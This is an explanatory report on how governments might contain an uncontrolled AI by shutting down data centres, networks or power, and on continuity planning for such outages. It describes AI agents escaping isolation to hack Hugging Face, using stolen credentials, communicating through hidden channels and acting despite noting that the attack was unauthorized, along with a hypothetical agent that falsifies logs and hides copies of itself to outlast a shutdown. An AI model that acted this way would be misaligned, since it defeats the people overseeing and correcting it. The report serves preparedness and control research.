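# Living without networks, payments and grid control: resilience planning for an AI emergency

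## What an AI emergency could force governments to switch off

Resilience planning for an AI emergency concerns how a society would keep water, food, medicine and payments going if its government had to shut down the infrastructure supporting an AI system that nobody controlled any longer. Most of that infrastructure also has other uses. Large AI models run in data centres, reach the outside world through the internet and draw electricity from the grids that supply hospitals and water pumps. Some researchers have therefore proposed that, in the worst case, authorities cut networks or power over wide areas to stop a runaway system. No government has tried this, but planners have spent decades studying the consequences of losing power and communications for other reasons, such as nuclear war, solar storms and equipment failure.

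### Loss of control

The emergency considered here is a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses the term for situations where at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". General-purpose systems can handle a wide variety of tasks, and include the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The review's glossary instead refers to "no clear path to regaining control". The difference matters for planning because a government can prepare for an emergency in which regaining control is extremely costly but still possible.

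Loss of control begins when operators can no longer turn an AI system off. In ordinary misuse, a criminal directs a model to write scam messages or attack a bank, and the police can go after the criminal. In an ordinary failure, a model invents a fact or loses track of a long job, and the operator corrects it or turns it off. Loss of control can overlap with misuse, since Bengio and colleagues allow that somebody might deliberately build or instruct a system to undermine human control. They set aside a slower process in which people hand so many decisions to AI that oversight fades without any system resisting it. To actively undermine control, a system would need the ability to defeat oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a position that gave it the chance, such as access to cloud computing or an energy grid.

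Others set a lower threshold for loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviews 130 works, extracts 12 concrete scenarios and sorts them by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. It distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" falls below the threshold that US agencies use for national-level events, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. Emergency planning has most to offer for "bounded" loss of control, the degree in between, where people can still contain the event, though perhaps with heavy losses.

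In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own servers. People therefore regained control without switching off anything the public relies on. The episode arguably met the EU's wording for a few days but fell well short of the international review's. It can also take days to identify the source of an intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed this one on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July.

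Experts still disagree about how likely the severe version is. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities, in particular the ability to operate on their own for long periods. Part of that judgment is now out of date, because in the July incident agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) worked together for days across two companies' systems, taking actions that no human had directed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 experiments on eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-replication, and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The models in those experiments also date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating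 is of little use for judging the systems of late 2026.

### Three classes of response

Containment means stopping an uncontrolled system from acting or spreading by cutting off what it runs on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) lists five things that an advanced AI system would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. They are roughly in order of how much shutting each one down would harm bystanders, with power the worst. The framework bases three classes of response on this list.

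Class 0 covers anything up to the disruption of a single data centre. A developer isolates the system, monitors it more closely or switches off the facility without outside help. The response to the July incident was Class 0. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model chiefly responsible, and Hugging Face dealt with the intrusion on its own machines.

Class 1 measures affect infrastructure that many other people share. Authorities might shut down whole regions of a cloud provider, cut or segment networks, or disable autonomous machines. Gruetzemacher expects a sudden jump at this point, because a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread well beyond two or three. These measures work only if authorities can reach the infrastructure the AI depends on. A system that had copied itself onto consumer devices might survive them.

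Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure over wide areas, especially power and industrial production. Gruetzemacher expects it to affect billions of people by cutting off medical care, food and water. He would use it only if the disempowerment of humanity were imminent, and then only with extremely confident verification and approval from the highest political authority. Drastic containment extends beyond a single facility and shuts down infrastructure that the public also depends on. It includes all of Class 2 and much of Class 1.

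Under Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb, an incident should threaten about as much damage as the measure itself would cause, so the harm from an outage is part of the decision. A government that doesn't know what two weeks without networks would do to its population cannot tell whether it has reached the threshold for Class 1, and one that overestimates the harm will wait too long. His argument that resilience makes leaders readier to act also assumes that they weigh this harm.

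### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents by cause. In an accidental loss of control, nothing is working against the responders. For example, many AI agents might react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a stock-market "flash crash", and drain a market or an energy supply. Breaking the links between the agents stops the problem. In an adversarial loss of control, the AI system works to escape human control and adapts to each countermeasure.

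For accidents he proposes circuit breakers that are installed beforehand, trip automatically at a set threshold and can be reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading during steep falls, power grids disconnect equipment when their frequency strays too far, and nuclear reactors have a rapid shutdown called a SCRAM. A good breaker also fails safe, so the systems disconnect if the breaker itself is compromised.

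He proposes responding to an adversary with an escalation ladder modeled on nuclear strategy. Responders take increasingly severe steps, each requiring approval from a higher level of authority, and hold each step until they have verified that the threat is gone. Holding a step is the hardest part, but restoring service before neutralization (the removal of every working or dormant copy of the system) would undo their progress. Breakers are politically easy to adopt because they resemble safety devices that people already accept, while preparing for escalation requires the sort of authorization that governments use for national security.

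Gruetzemacher's examples run as follows.

| Class | Reach | Escalation against an adversary | Circuit breakers for an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to one facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, countermeasure AI | Automatic kill switches, closed test environments, checkpoints that need human approval |
| 1 | Restrictions on shared infrastructure | Network segmentation or shutdown, denial of computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network segmentation, emergency controls on computing |
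| 2 | Widespread shutdown | Shutdown of power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure |

The scheme depends on responders knowing which kind of incident they face, but Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification. The behavior of the July 2026 models suggests that it could be hard to tell the kinds of incident apart. The models evaded controls, used stolen credentials and coordinated through hidden channels, as an adversary would, but OpenAI says they were cheating on a test and had no larger aim of escaping human control.

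Gruetzemacher considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a shutdown caused by a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe, so a person has to decide to turn off the power. He allows an exception, with extreme thresholds, for cases where loss of control has already damaged people's ability to carry out containment.

### How power, networks and payments depend on one another

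A government would find it hard to switch off only one system. Mobile masts, telephone exchanges and data centres all need electricity. They have backup batteries and sometimes diesel generators, but a mast's batteries typically last for hours, and generators need fuel deliveries. Card terminals and cash machines often have no backup, so in a blackout many shops lose card payments almost at once, even while the banks' computers keep running.

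Electricity in turn needs telecommunications. Supply and demand on a grid must balance second by second. Grid control (the computers, telecommunications and staff that keep the balance) must constantly receive measurements from power stations and substations and send instructions back. Many grid operators have private links for this, so losing the public internet would not necessarily black out a country straight away, but it would cut control rooms off from weather forecasts, electricity markets, suppliers and some of their own staff. Engineers would have to drive to faults they normally fix remotely, and the control room might struggle to reach them by phone.

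Payments need both electricity and networks, because a card purchase is a series of messages between a shop, a card network and at least one bank. When payments stop, hauliers cannot easily buy diesel and suppliers do not know whether they will be paid, so the backup generators at hospitals and telephone exchanges soon run low on fuel. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, the largest pipeline for refined oil products in the United States, shows how a commercial failure can disrupt physical supply. George Franco, a retired US Army Special Forces officer, writes in *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the attack hit accounting and billing and disrupted the flow of fuel to the East Coast. A month before the attack, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said he was concerned that an attack that stopped financial institutions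 from tracking payments could set off a market collapse.

The damage depends on how long the shutdown lasts. Batteries, stored fuel, stocked shelves and the cash in people's wallets would cover only the first hours or days. Gruetzemacher thinks that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause enormous shocks to supply chains or their complete breakdown. He offers no model for this and acknowledges that it has no historical precedent, so it is an informed guess. If he is right, the boundary between his classes depends partly on duration, and a network shutdown that began as Class 1 could do Class 2 damage if neutralization dragged on.

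A fallback is a way to keep an essential service going without the digital system that normally provides it. Cash and paper ledgers can replace electronic payments, radio can replace telephones, and workers can operate valves by hand instead of by remote command. Franco suspects that a key lapse at Colonial was inadequate planning for a manual shutdown and restart. He recommends the US military's practice of naming primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means for each critical function. But backups that share a weakness can fail together. For example, a second card network that depends on the same grid and telephone lines as the first would not help in a blackout.

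### Credibility

Plans for drastic containment are of little use unless they are credible. A plan is credible if the government can carry it out, its leaders would order it when needed, and those it is meant to deter believe its leaders would order it. Evidence from blackouts, bunkers and crisis exercises should be assessed separately for each condition, because a country might be able to shut systems down but have no leader willing to give the order.

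*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI system fast enough.

Whether leaders would order a shutdown depends partly on whether the law allows it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill that the Office of Rep. Lieu announced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the government order a shutdown after a serious incident. British MPs have backed an amendment that would give ministers the power to close data centres in an AI emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September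 2026.

A government with the legal power to order a shutdown would still have to decide when to use it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and what would justify it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds no clear thresholds at which an incident should set off an emergency response. A leader considering Class 2 would have to accept a near-certain disaster to avoid one that might never happen. Public worry about AI is a poor guide to what people would accept. In a poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, but that does not show whether they would be willing to live without electricity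 for weeks.

Gruetzemacher hopes to deter the AI itself, so the AI would have to believe the threat. He argues that a system weighing whether it could seize control would find the outcome harder to predict if people had prepared to survive a shutdown and were therefore likely to order one. This assumes that the system plans ahead, knows about those preparations and takes them seriously, and he accepts that the argument doesn't apply to accidents. OpenAI's records from July show that one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but the intrusion continued. Nobody had threatened that agent with a shutdown, so the episode is only weak evidence about deterrence.

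## Whether a drastic shutdown could be carried out, and how long it would last

A government trying to shut down a runaway AI system would first have to find the computers running it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list this first among the emergency measures in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. They suggest tracing internet addresses and using tools that recognise AI-written text. If the system has reached only a few data centres, they expect the search to be easy and the shutdown to be relatively straightforward. If copies are running on home computers or a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), the search could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

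They consider drastic measures only for copies that have spread beyond data centres, so a government that knew every building where the system was running would have little reason to black out a region. They list shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic weapons and releasing cyber weapons as subjects for research, and they don't know whether any of these would work.

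Preparation could make the search easier. Most of the MIRI paper is about a planned, coordinated halt to dangerous AI work, and Barnett and colleagues grade the tools for it by how ready the technology is. Governments could already track AI chips through manufacturers and inspect data centres. The lowest grade, for technology without working prototypes, goes to chips that report their own location and to oversight of personal computers. So authorities could map data centres fairly well but would know least about the places where a search is hardest. Barnett and colleagues also propose trying to slow an escaped system's spread with identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance job sites, and with campaigns asking people not to cooperate with it.

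### When the location is known

Colgan and colleagues consider the easier case, in which the system runs on identifiable hardware. They put the possible responses in order, with cutting electricity last because it is the most damaging and least precise.

| Rung | Action | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
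| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from networks, cancellation of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
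| 5 | Compulsory disconnection from networks | Network companies, internet exchanges, the data centre's landlord | Officials must reach many private firms, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

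Colgan and colleagues already see signs of trouble on the first two rungs, since AI agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring and have acquired credentials unknown to their operators. Companies are trying to strengthen these rungs. OpenAI overhauled its response system after the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Automatic shutdown could save the minutes or hours that people need to agree on what is happening, but it can't reach copies outside the company's machines.

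The early steps can fail because the developer won't act, for commercial or legal reasons, or because it can't. The system may have turned the developer's own monitoring against it, or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. In an ordinary industrial accident, all of these failures would happen together only through very bad luck. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable adversary would try to cause them all at once by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

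An invented case illustrates the problem. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new credentials for itself. It extracts payments that it presents as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. By then the first three rungs have failed, and the remaining ones depend on the data centre's operator, the network companies and the utility.

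Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a case of middling severity, because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. They also exclude agents that can move to other computers faster than people can detect them and order a shutdown, since cutting the power probably wouldn't stop those. That leaves a fairly narrow range of incidents, in which the system is dangerous enough to justify cutting its power but confined enough for the cut to work. These incidents could also be hard to monitor. Running a model takes much less computing than training one, so an escaped system could operate from sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those where it was trained.

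### Backup power and electricity law

Ordering the utility to cut power immediately might not stop the machines, because data centres have their own generators. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which facilities lost their grid connection and kept running. *Data Centers and Outages* (Gottlieb) describes a similar case in Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centres. It cites the state's environmental agency as saying that a substation fire in the summer of 2025 left data centres in Loudoun County on backup power for several days. In July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators during a heatwave so that homes could draw more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

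A hurried order to disconnect many data centres at once could also endanger everyone else's electricity supply while the AI kept running on diesel. Quartz (2026) reported that when facilities in Fairfax County, also in Virginia, all switched to their generators at once, the grid operator and the local utility had to scramble to prevent widespread blackouts. A sudden fall in demand is as much of a problem for a grid as a sudden loss of supply.

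Some data centres may soon not need the grid. Developers plan 59 that would generate their own electricity on site, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, according to figures from the research firm Cleanview in Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Some may never open because of local opposition and worries about reliability. If the others open, a utility may have little or nothing to disconnect, and officials would have to stop the generators or cut off their fuel.

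A shutdown faces legal obstacles as well as physical ones. Robinson Meyer explains in Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) that US grid rules don't provide for an industrial customer that officials must disconnect urgently, or for a computing facility whose activity could harm people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the process could give the AI system time to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues still regard the courts as the realistic route if companies refuse to act, and call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop".

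Federal officials have emergency powers over electricity, but the best-known recent use of them was to keep a power plant available, which is a poor precedent for cutting off a customer. *The President and the Power Grid*, a Michigan Law Review article, opens with this case, in which the Department of Energy ordered a Michigan utility in May 2025 to halt the plant's planned retirement. Colgan and colleagues' finding is about acting both quickly and lawfully. A president willing to act first and defend the decision in court later might move faster, though utility staff would still have to decide whether to obey.

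### Shutting down the internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is the most detailed public analysis of how to respond to an AI that has already spread around the world. Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, assumes that the AI is globally distributed or soon will be, and that somebody has established that it poses an imminent and catastrophic danger. He considers only measures with worldwide reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice, namely an internet shutdown, an electromagnetic pulse and specialised AI tools. He does not cover cutting power to particular data centres.

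The internet has few central points from which anyone could shut it down. Many separately owned networks pass traffic to one another and can route around a failure. To shut it down, the US government would need to control nearly all of the large companies that carry backbone traffic at once, and most of them are probably based outside the United States. If it could command only the American ones, it might at most cut the country off from the rest of the internet.

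Control of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses is more concentrated. Twelve organisations run its top level. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer therefore thinks this system might be an easier target. But a capable AI could manage with the numerical addresses alone, so a shutdown would cut the public off from most of the services it uses and might hardly affect the AI.

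Physical disconnection would be more robust but much harder to organise. Networks connect to one another at more than 1,000 exchange points. There are also more than 600 active or planned submarine cables, as well as satellites and the private lines of large content companies. Vermeer estimates that disconnecting the exchanges would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, after nearly unanimous agreement among governments. He considers a complete physical disconnection impossible to carry out in time to be useful.

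A partial shutdown is more plausible, because a small number of large sites carry a disproportionate share of the traffic. Closing them would cause serious disruption and could cut off some regions entirely, while slower routes survived elsewhere. Copying a large model takes far more capacity than sending short instructions, so a partial shutdown would probably do more to slow the system's spread than to stop existing copies from working together. The harm to people would still be widespread. Vermeer lists industrial control, finance, public safety, traffic control and military functions among the systems that depend on the internet, and expects massive economic harm if nobody has prepared.

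Any of these versions would need the consent of more than one government, because the AI could keep running in a country that refused. Vermeer concludes that countries would have to plan before a crisis, since negotiations started during one would take too long. When he wrote in November 2025, an AI that could find its own way around a damaged internet was mostly hypothetical. The agents in the July 2026 incident coordinated through hidden channels, which strengthens his doubts about what a network shutdown would achieve.

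### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids. Vermeer includes it because it is one of very few ways a single country could quickly affect computers across the world. He then sets out the conditions under which using it would make sense.

The pulse would have to damage enough of the AI's hardware, and nobody can find out in advance whether it would. Damage depends on a device's wiring, position and built-in protection, and on the walls around it. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside about tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities may be similarly well shielded. Long power lines are more exposed, so a pulse might damage the public's electricity supply and leave many of the AI's computers intact, though the AI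 would also lose its mains power.

The United States would also need enough warheads of suitable design and the means to deliver them. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong field, above 75 percent of the maximum, over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. He derived these rough figures from a 2010 technical report. A government that accepted weaker fields or aimed only at known data centres would need far fewer detonations. The explosions would also have to be spaced out so the atmosphere could recover between them, and nobody knows how long that takes.

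Vermeer's other two conditions are that the pulse must damage the AI more than it damages humanity's ability to fight back, and that other nuclear powers must not retaliate. The first would not be met if the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups while people had lost their computers, telephones and power. The second is difficult because American warheads exploding over other nuclear powers' territory would look to them like the start of a nuclear war, so Washington would need to persuade them of its intentions beforehand.

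He finds it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold for a worldwide pulse. If authorities know which sites to target, he thinks they would do better to cut power to a cluster of data centres or to a region. But Colgan and colleagues found that cutting power is legally slow and weak in practice.

### Who may order a shutdown

No US law yet guarantees that anyone can order the shutdown of an AI system. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down, suspend or slow a model that posed an unacceptable risk to public safety or national security. The department would act in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of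 national intelligence (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Companies would also have to report serious safety incidents. The bill would apply to AI companies that generate at least $500 million a year, according to a POLITICO report relayed by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026).

DW, the German broadcaster, explains that a company would disable or throttle its own technical processes; despite the name, there is no physical switch. The bill thus strengthens the third rung of Colgan and colleagues' ladder. It would have covered the July incident, in which OpenAI controlled its own models. In the invented case of the adapted hacking agent, however, an order to the original developer would achieve little, and the mid-sized firm running the agent might be too small for the law to apply. Colgan and colleagues similarly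 criticise current proposals for covering who should decide to stop a system but neglecting how to stop it.

In August, Rep. Ted Lieu said he wanted the bill to become law before the end of the year, citing further hacks by AI agents (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

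In Britain, members of the House of Lords called for a kill switch, which the government rejected in September. In October, MPs proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on closing data centres. It will have no force unless Parliament passes the bill with it included, which the government's earlier refusal makes doubtful. The amendment would reach further than the American bill in one respect, because ministers could order a data centre to close even if the model's developer had no control over what ran inside. But they would need to know which data centres to close, and they could do nothing about copies of the model abroad.

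Both proposals, as described so far, deal with companies or facilities, and neither is a plan for drastic containment. A leader who wanted to cut off a whole country's networks or electricity to stop an AI would still rely on general emergency powers.

### Neutralization and the length of a shutdown

The length of a shutdown would depend mainly on how long it took to neutralize the AI. Gruetzemacher expects that if authorities reconnected everything while copies remained hidden, the threat would probably return at nearly its original size. The public would have gone through an outage that only delayed the threat.

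After an accident, engineers might need only a short time to check the machines, which could run in a restricted "safe mode" in the meantime. But an adversary would prepare for the search. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits copies of itself across many people's devices before the shutdown and leaves behind a small program to follow the news. When authorities seemed to be relaxing, the program would restart the system, which would know how its first attempt had failed.

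A network shutdown would also slow the search for copies. Vermeer notes that people would have to coordinate the eradication without the internet. Investigators could no longer examine machines remotely or send out a software fix, and would have to visit sites or bring equipment in. The more complete the shutdown, the longer it would probably take to neutralize the AI.

Vermeer's remaining option is to use specialised AI tools against the rogue system. One version, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing capacity that the rogue system needs. The other, a hunter/killer AI, would look for the rogue system's copies and delete them. Its makers could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to find computing power wherever it could. But the hunter/killer AI would need enough freedom to beat an adaptable opponent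 while remaining under human control, and that may not be possible. Vermeer regards both tools as speculative. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be more useful for neutralization than for containment, since they can't quickly cut the rogue system off from what it runs on.

These tools would need working networks to travel through. A government that had just shut its networks down would have to reopen some of them, and the rogue system could use them too. Vermeer suggests releasing the tools before restricting the internet, which avoids the problem only if the tools find most copies of the system before the restrictions begin.

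Gruetzemacher identifies one sure method, leaving some or all of the containment in place indefinitely. Authorities might restore power but keep networks and consumer devices disconnected, or replace the network and computing equipment altogether. He doubts any government would choose this unless the incident had nearly destroyed humanity. A surviving system would probably stay quiet, so pressure to reconnect would grow as signs of danger disappeared. Leaders would have to weigh the outage's visible daily harm against a remaining risk they couldn't measure, because nobody could prove that the last copy was gone.

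AI services could stay off much longer than anything else. Barnett and colleagues outline a plan called Last-minute Wake-up, in which governments act only after substantial harm. An emergency response comes first, followed by worldwide monitoring of AI computing, under which authorities might shut off AI chips completely or allow only work they had verified. The researchers hope to leave consumer computers alone, unless advanced models had already spread or dangerous AI needed very little computing power.

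### Hours, weeks or months

Neither Gruetzemacher nor Vermeer estimates how long neutralization would take, and there is no past case to measure. But their analyses suggest which situations would lead to short or long outages, which is enough to sort the evidence from other disasters by duration.

An outage would last from a few hours to a day or two if circuit breakers had stopped an accident, or if investigators had immediately traced an escape to a few buildings. Supplies on hand would cover most needs, and much would depend on whether engineers could restart what they had switched off. An outage this short is an optimistic case if the system is adversarial. Tracing the July 2026 intrusion to its source took four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If authorities had cut public networks on the first day, they would have spent most of that week without knowing which system they were trying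 to remove.

A shutdown is more likely to last weeks if an adversarial system has entered many organisations that have been identified. Staff would have to search, clean and restart machines at each one, as they would at the few hundred victims in Colgan and colleagues' example. Over weeks, stored supplies run out, so survival depends on deliveries of fuel, food and medicine and on people keeping essential services going by hand. Power might return well before networks, provided authorities were confident the AI couldn't use it.

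An outage could last months if copies of the AI had spread to consumer devices, if governments decided to replace equipment, or if the shutdown had caused physical damage. An electromagnetic pulse would fall in this category whatever happened to the AI, because a damaged grid has to be repaired before it can be switched back on. During an outage this long, a country has to produce and distribute necessities without its usual systems, and outside help may not come if its neighbours have shut down too. A city that coped well with a one-day blackout is good evidence for the first of these durations, but very weak evidence for an outage of months.

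## Continuity-of-government programs: plans, audits and exercises

During a shutdown lasting weeks, somebody would have to keep the shutdown order in force, judge when to lift it and govern a country whose ordinary networks were off. Continuity of government is planning to keep lawful leadership and essential state functions working through a catastrophe. It is part of the resilience that Gruetzemacher thinks would make leaders more willing to order drastic containment. The United States has prepared for a similar disruption since the early Cold War, when planners feared a Soviet nuclear strike on Washington.

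### From bunkers to dispersed offices

Planners first had to settle who would be in charge. Under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, the presidency passes to the vice president, then the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet. One cabinet member stays away when the others gather for the State of the Union address.

Surviving officials also needed somewhere to work, so in the early 1950s the military dug a backup Pentagon into Raven Rock, a mountain in Pennsylvania. Civilian officials would go to Mount Weather in Virginia. It is still an emergency operations centre, according to *National Continuity Programs* (2020) by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates continuity planning across the executive branch. Congress had a bunker beneath a West Virginia resort until *The Washington Post* revealed it in 1992.

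The journalist Garrett Graff tells this history in *Raven Rock* (2017), whose subtitle calls it the government's "Secret Plan to Save Itself". Cold War planners also planned for the public: the Post Office would register the dead, and the National Park Service would run refugee camps. Until 1988 the Federal Reserve kept several billion dollars in banknotes in a bunker at Culpeper, Virginia, to replace lost cash in the eastern half of the country. These programs rarely included such a payment fallback for ordinary people. According to Graff, the public's shelters decayed while those for the leadership survived.

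Later presidents put more weight on spreading the work out than on moving people to bunkers. President George W. Bush's 2007 policy required agencies to disperse leaders, staff and infrastructure, and to build continuity into daily operations because an interruption might come without warning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Continuity Policy*. FEMA turned the policy into detailed requirements in *Federal Continuity Directive 1* (2008). President Obama replaced the Bush policy in July 2016 with Presidential Policy Directive 40 (PPD-40). FEMA began rewriting its directives with the *Continuity Planning Framework for the Federal Executive Branch* (2023), which relies less on having time to relocate.

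The policy at the top of this structure is now uncertain. On 19 January 2025, his last full day in office, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 32, which has the same title as PPD-40, "National Continuity Policy". It presumably replaces PPD-40, but the White House does not appear to have published it, and the Federation of American Scientists' list of Biden's memoranda ends at number 25. According to the White House, an executive order signed the same day moved some continuity duties to a "Restricted Principals Committee" created by the memorandum.

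Two months later, President Trump's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) gave the national security adviser 180 days to review national continuity policies, including the new memorandum, and recommend changes. That deadline passed in September 2025, and no new continuity policy is public. FEMA's published directives, which still cite PPD-40, are therefore the best available guide to how the programs work.

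### Twelve hours and thirty days

Agencies first decide which of their functions they cannot delay. FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management* lists eight "National Essential Functions" that the federal government must maintain in any catastrophe, including preserving constitutional government, defending the country, responding to attacks and disasters, and protecting the economy. An agency function that must run continuously to support one of the eight has the highest priority. For every essential function, a named official sets the longest tolerable interruption, then lists the staff, equipment, data and premises the function needs.

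An agency must resume all its essential functions as soon as possible, and within 12 hours of activating its plan. Some functions allow no interruption. The agency must then sustain its essential functions for at least 30 days or until normal operations resume. FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024) also requires agencies to plan for disruptions longer than 30 days, but sets no minimum beyond that. Of the outages described earlier, the requirement covers a shutdown of a few weeks and leaves one of several months to each agency's judgement.

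One sample entry in FEMA's forms describes an alternate site with lodging, food, water and backup power for 12 people for 30 days, ready within two hours. Another calls for four civil engineers with security clearances at an alternate site within eight hours. Real sites may be far larger than these examples, but the forms are used to plan for officials and their workspaces.

An agency has four ways to keep a function going. It can spread the work over several places all the time, harden a site against damage, move staff to an alternate site, or use devolution, the transfer of legal authority to staff elsewhere. Devolution suits functions that cannot stop, because nobody has to travel. The receiving staff train every year and test their equipment. The plan sets out what starts the transfer, which can be a decision by leaders (an "active" trigger) or, when leaders are unavailable, events that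 meet criteria written beforehand (a "passive" trigger).

A deliberate network shutdown could set off passive triggers by mistake. Planners wrote these triggers for cases where headquarters has been destroyed or disabled, but a shutdown might cut off a headquarters that was still working. Staff elsewhere could then conclude that authority had passed to them, and two offices might give conflicting orders about when to reconnect. An agency could avoid this by telling its devolution staff about the shutdown beforehand, if it had time.

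Emergency communications systems are supposed to prevent such confusion. A White House directive sets the minimum equipment that the more important agencies must have at headquarters and alternate sites. The Government Emergency Telecommunications Service gives officials' calls priority on commercial telephone networks, but this doesn't help if authorities have switched the network off. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates an emergency shortwave radio system, which works without commercial networks. FEMA has equipped dozens of private radio stations with generators and emergency links so that a president could still address the public.

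Working from home helps much less. FEMA accepts it only where commercial infrastructure still functions, and requires agencies to keep a physical site regardless. It also tells agencies to list the outside organisations they depend on and suggests asking whether each has its own continuity plan, but such a plan may assume working phones.

### What happened on 11 September 2001

The best-known activation came on the morning of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, found in 2004 that the White House asked for continuity measures at 9:59, more than an hour after the first aircraft hit the World Trade Center and 22 minutes after another hit the Pentagon. President Bush, who spent much of the day aboard Air Force One, told the commission that he could not reach some key officials for a time and that his line to the vice president kept cutting off.

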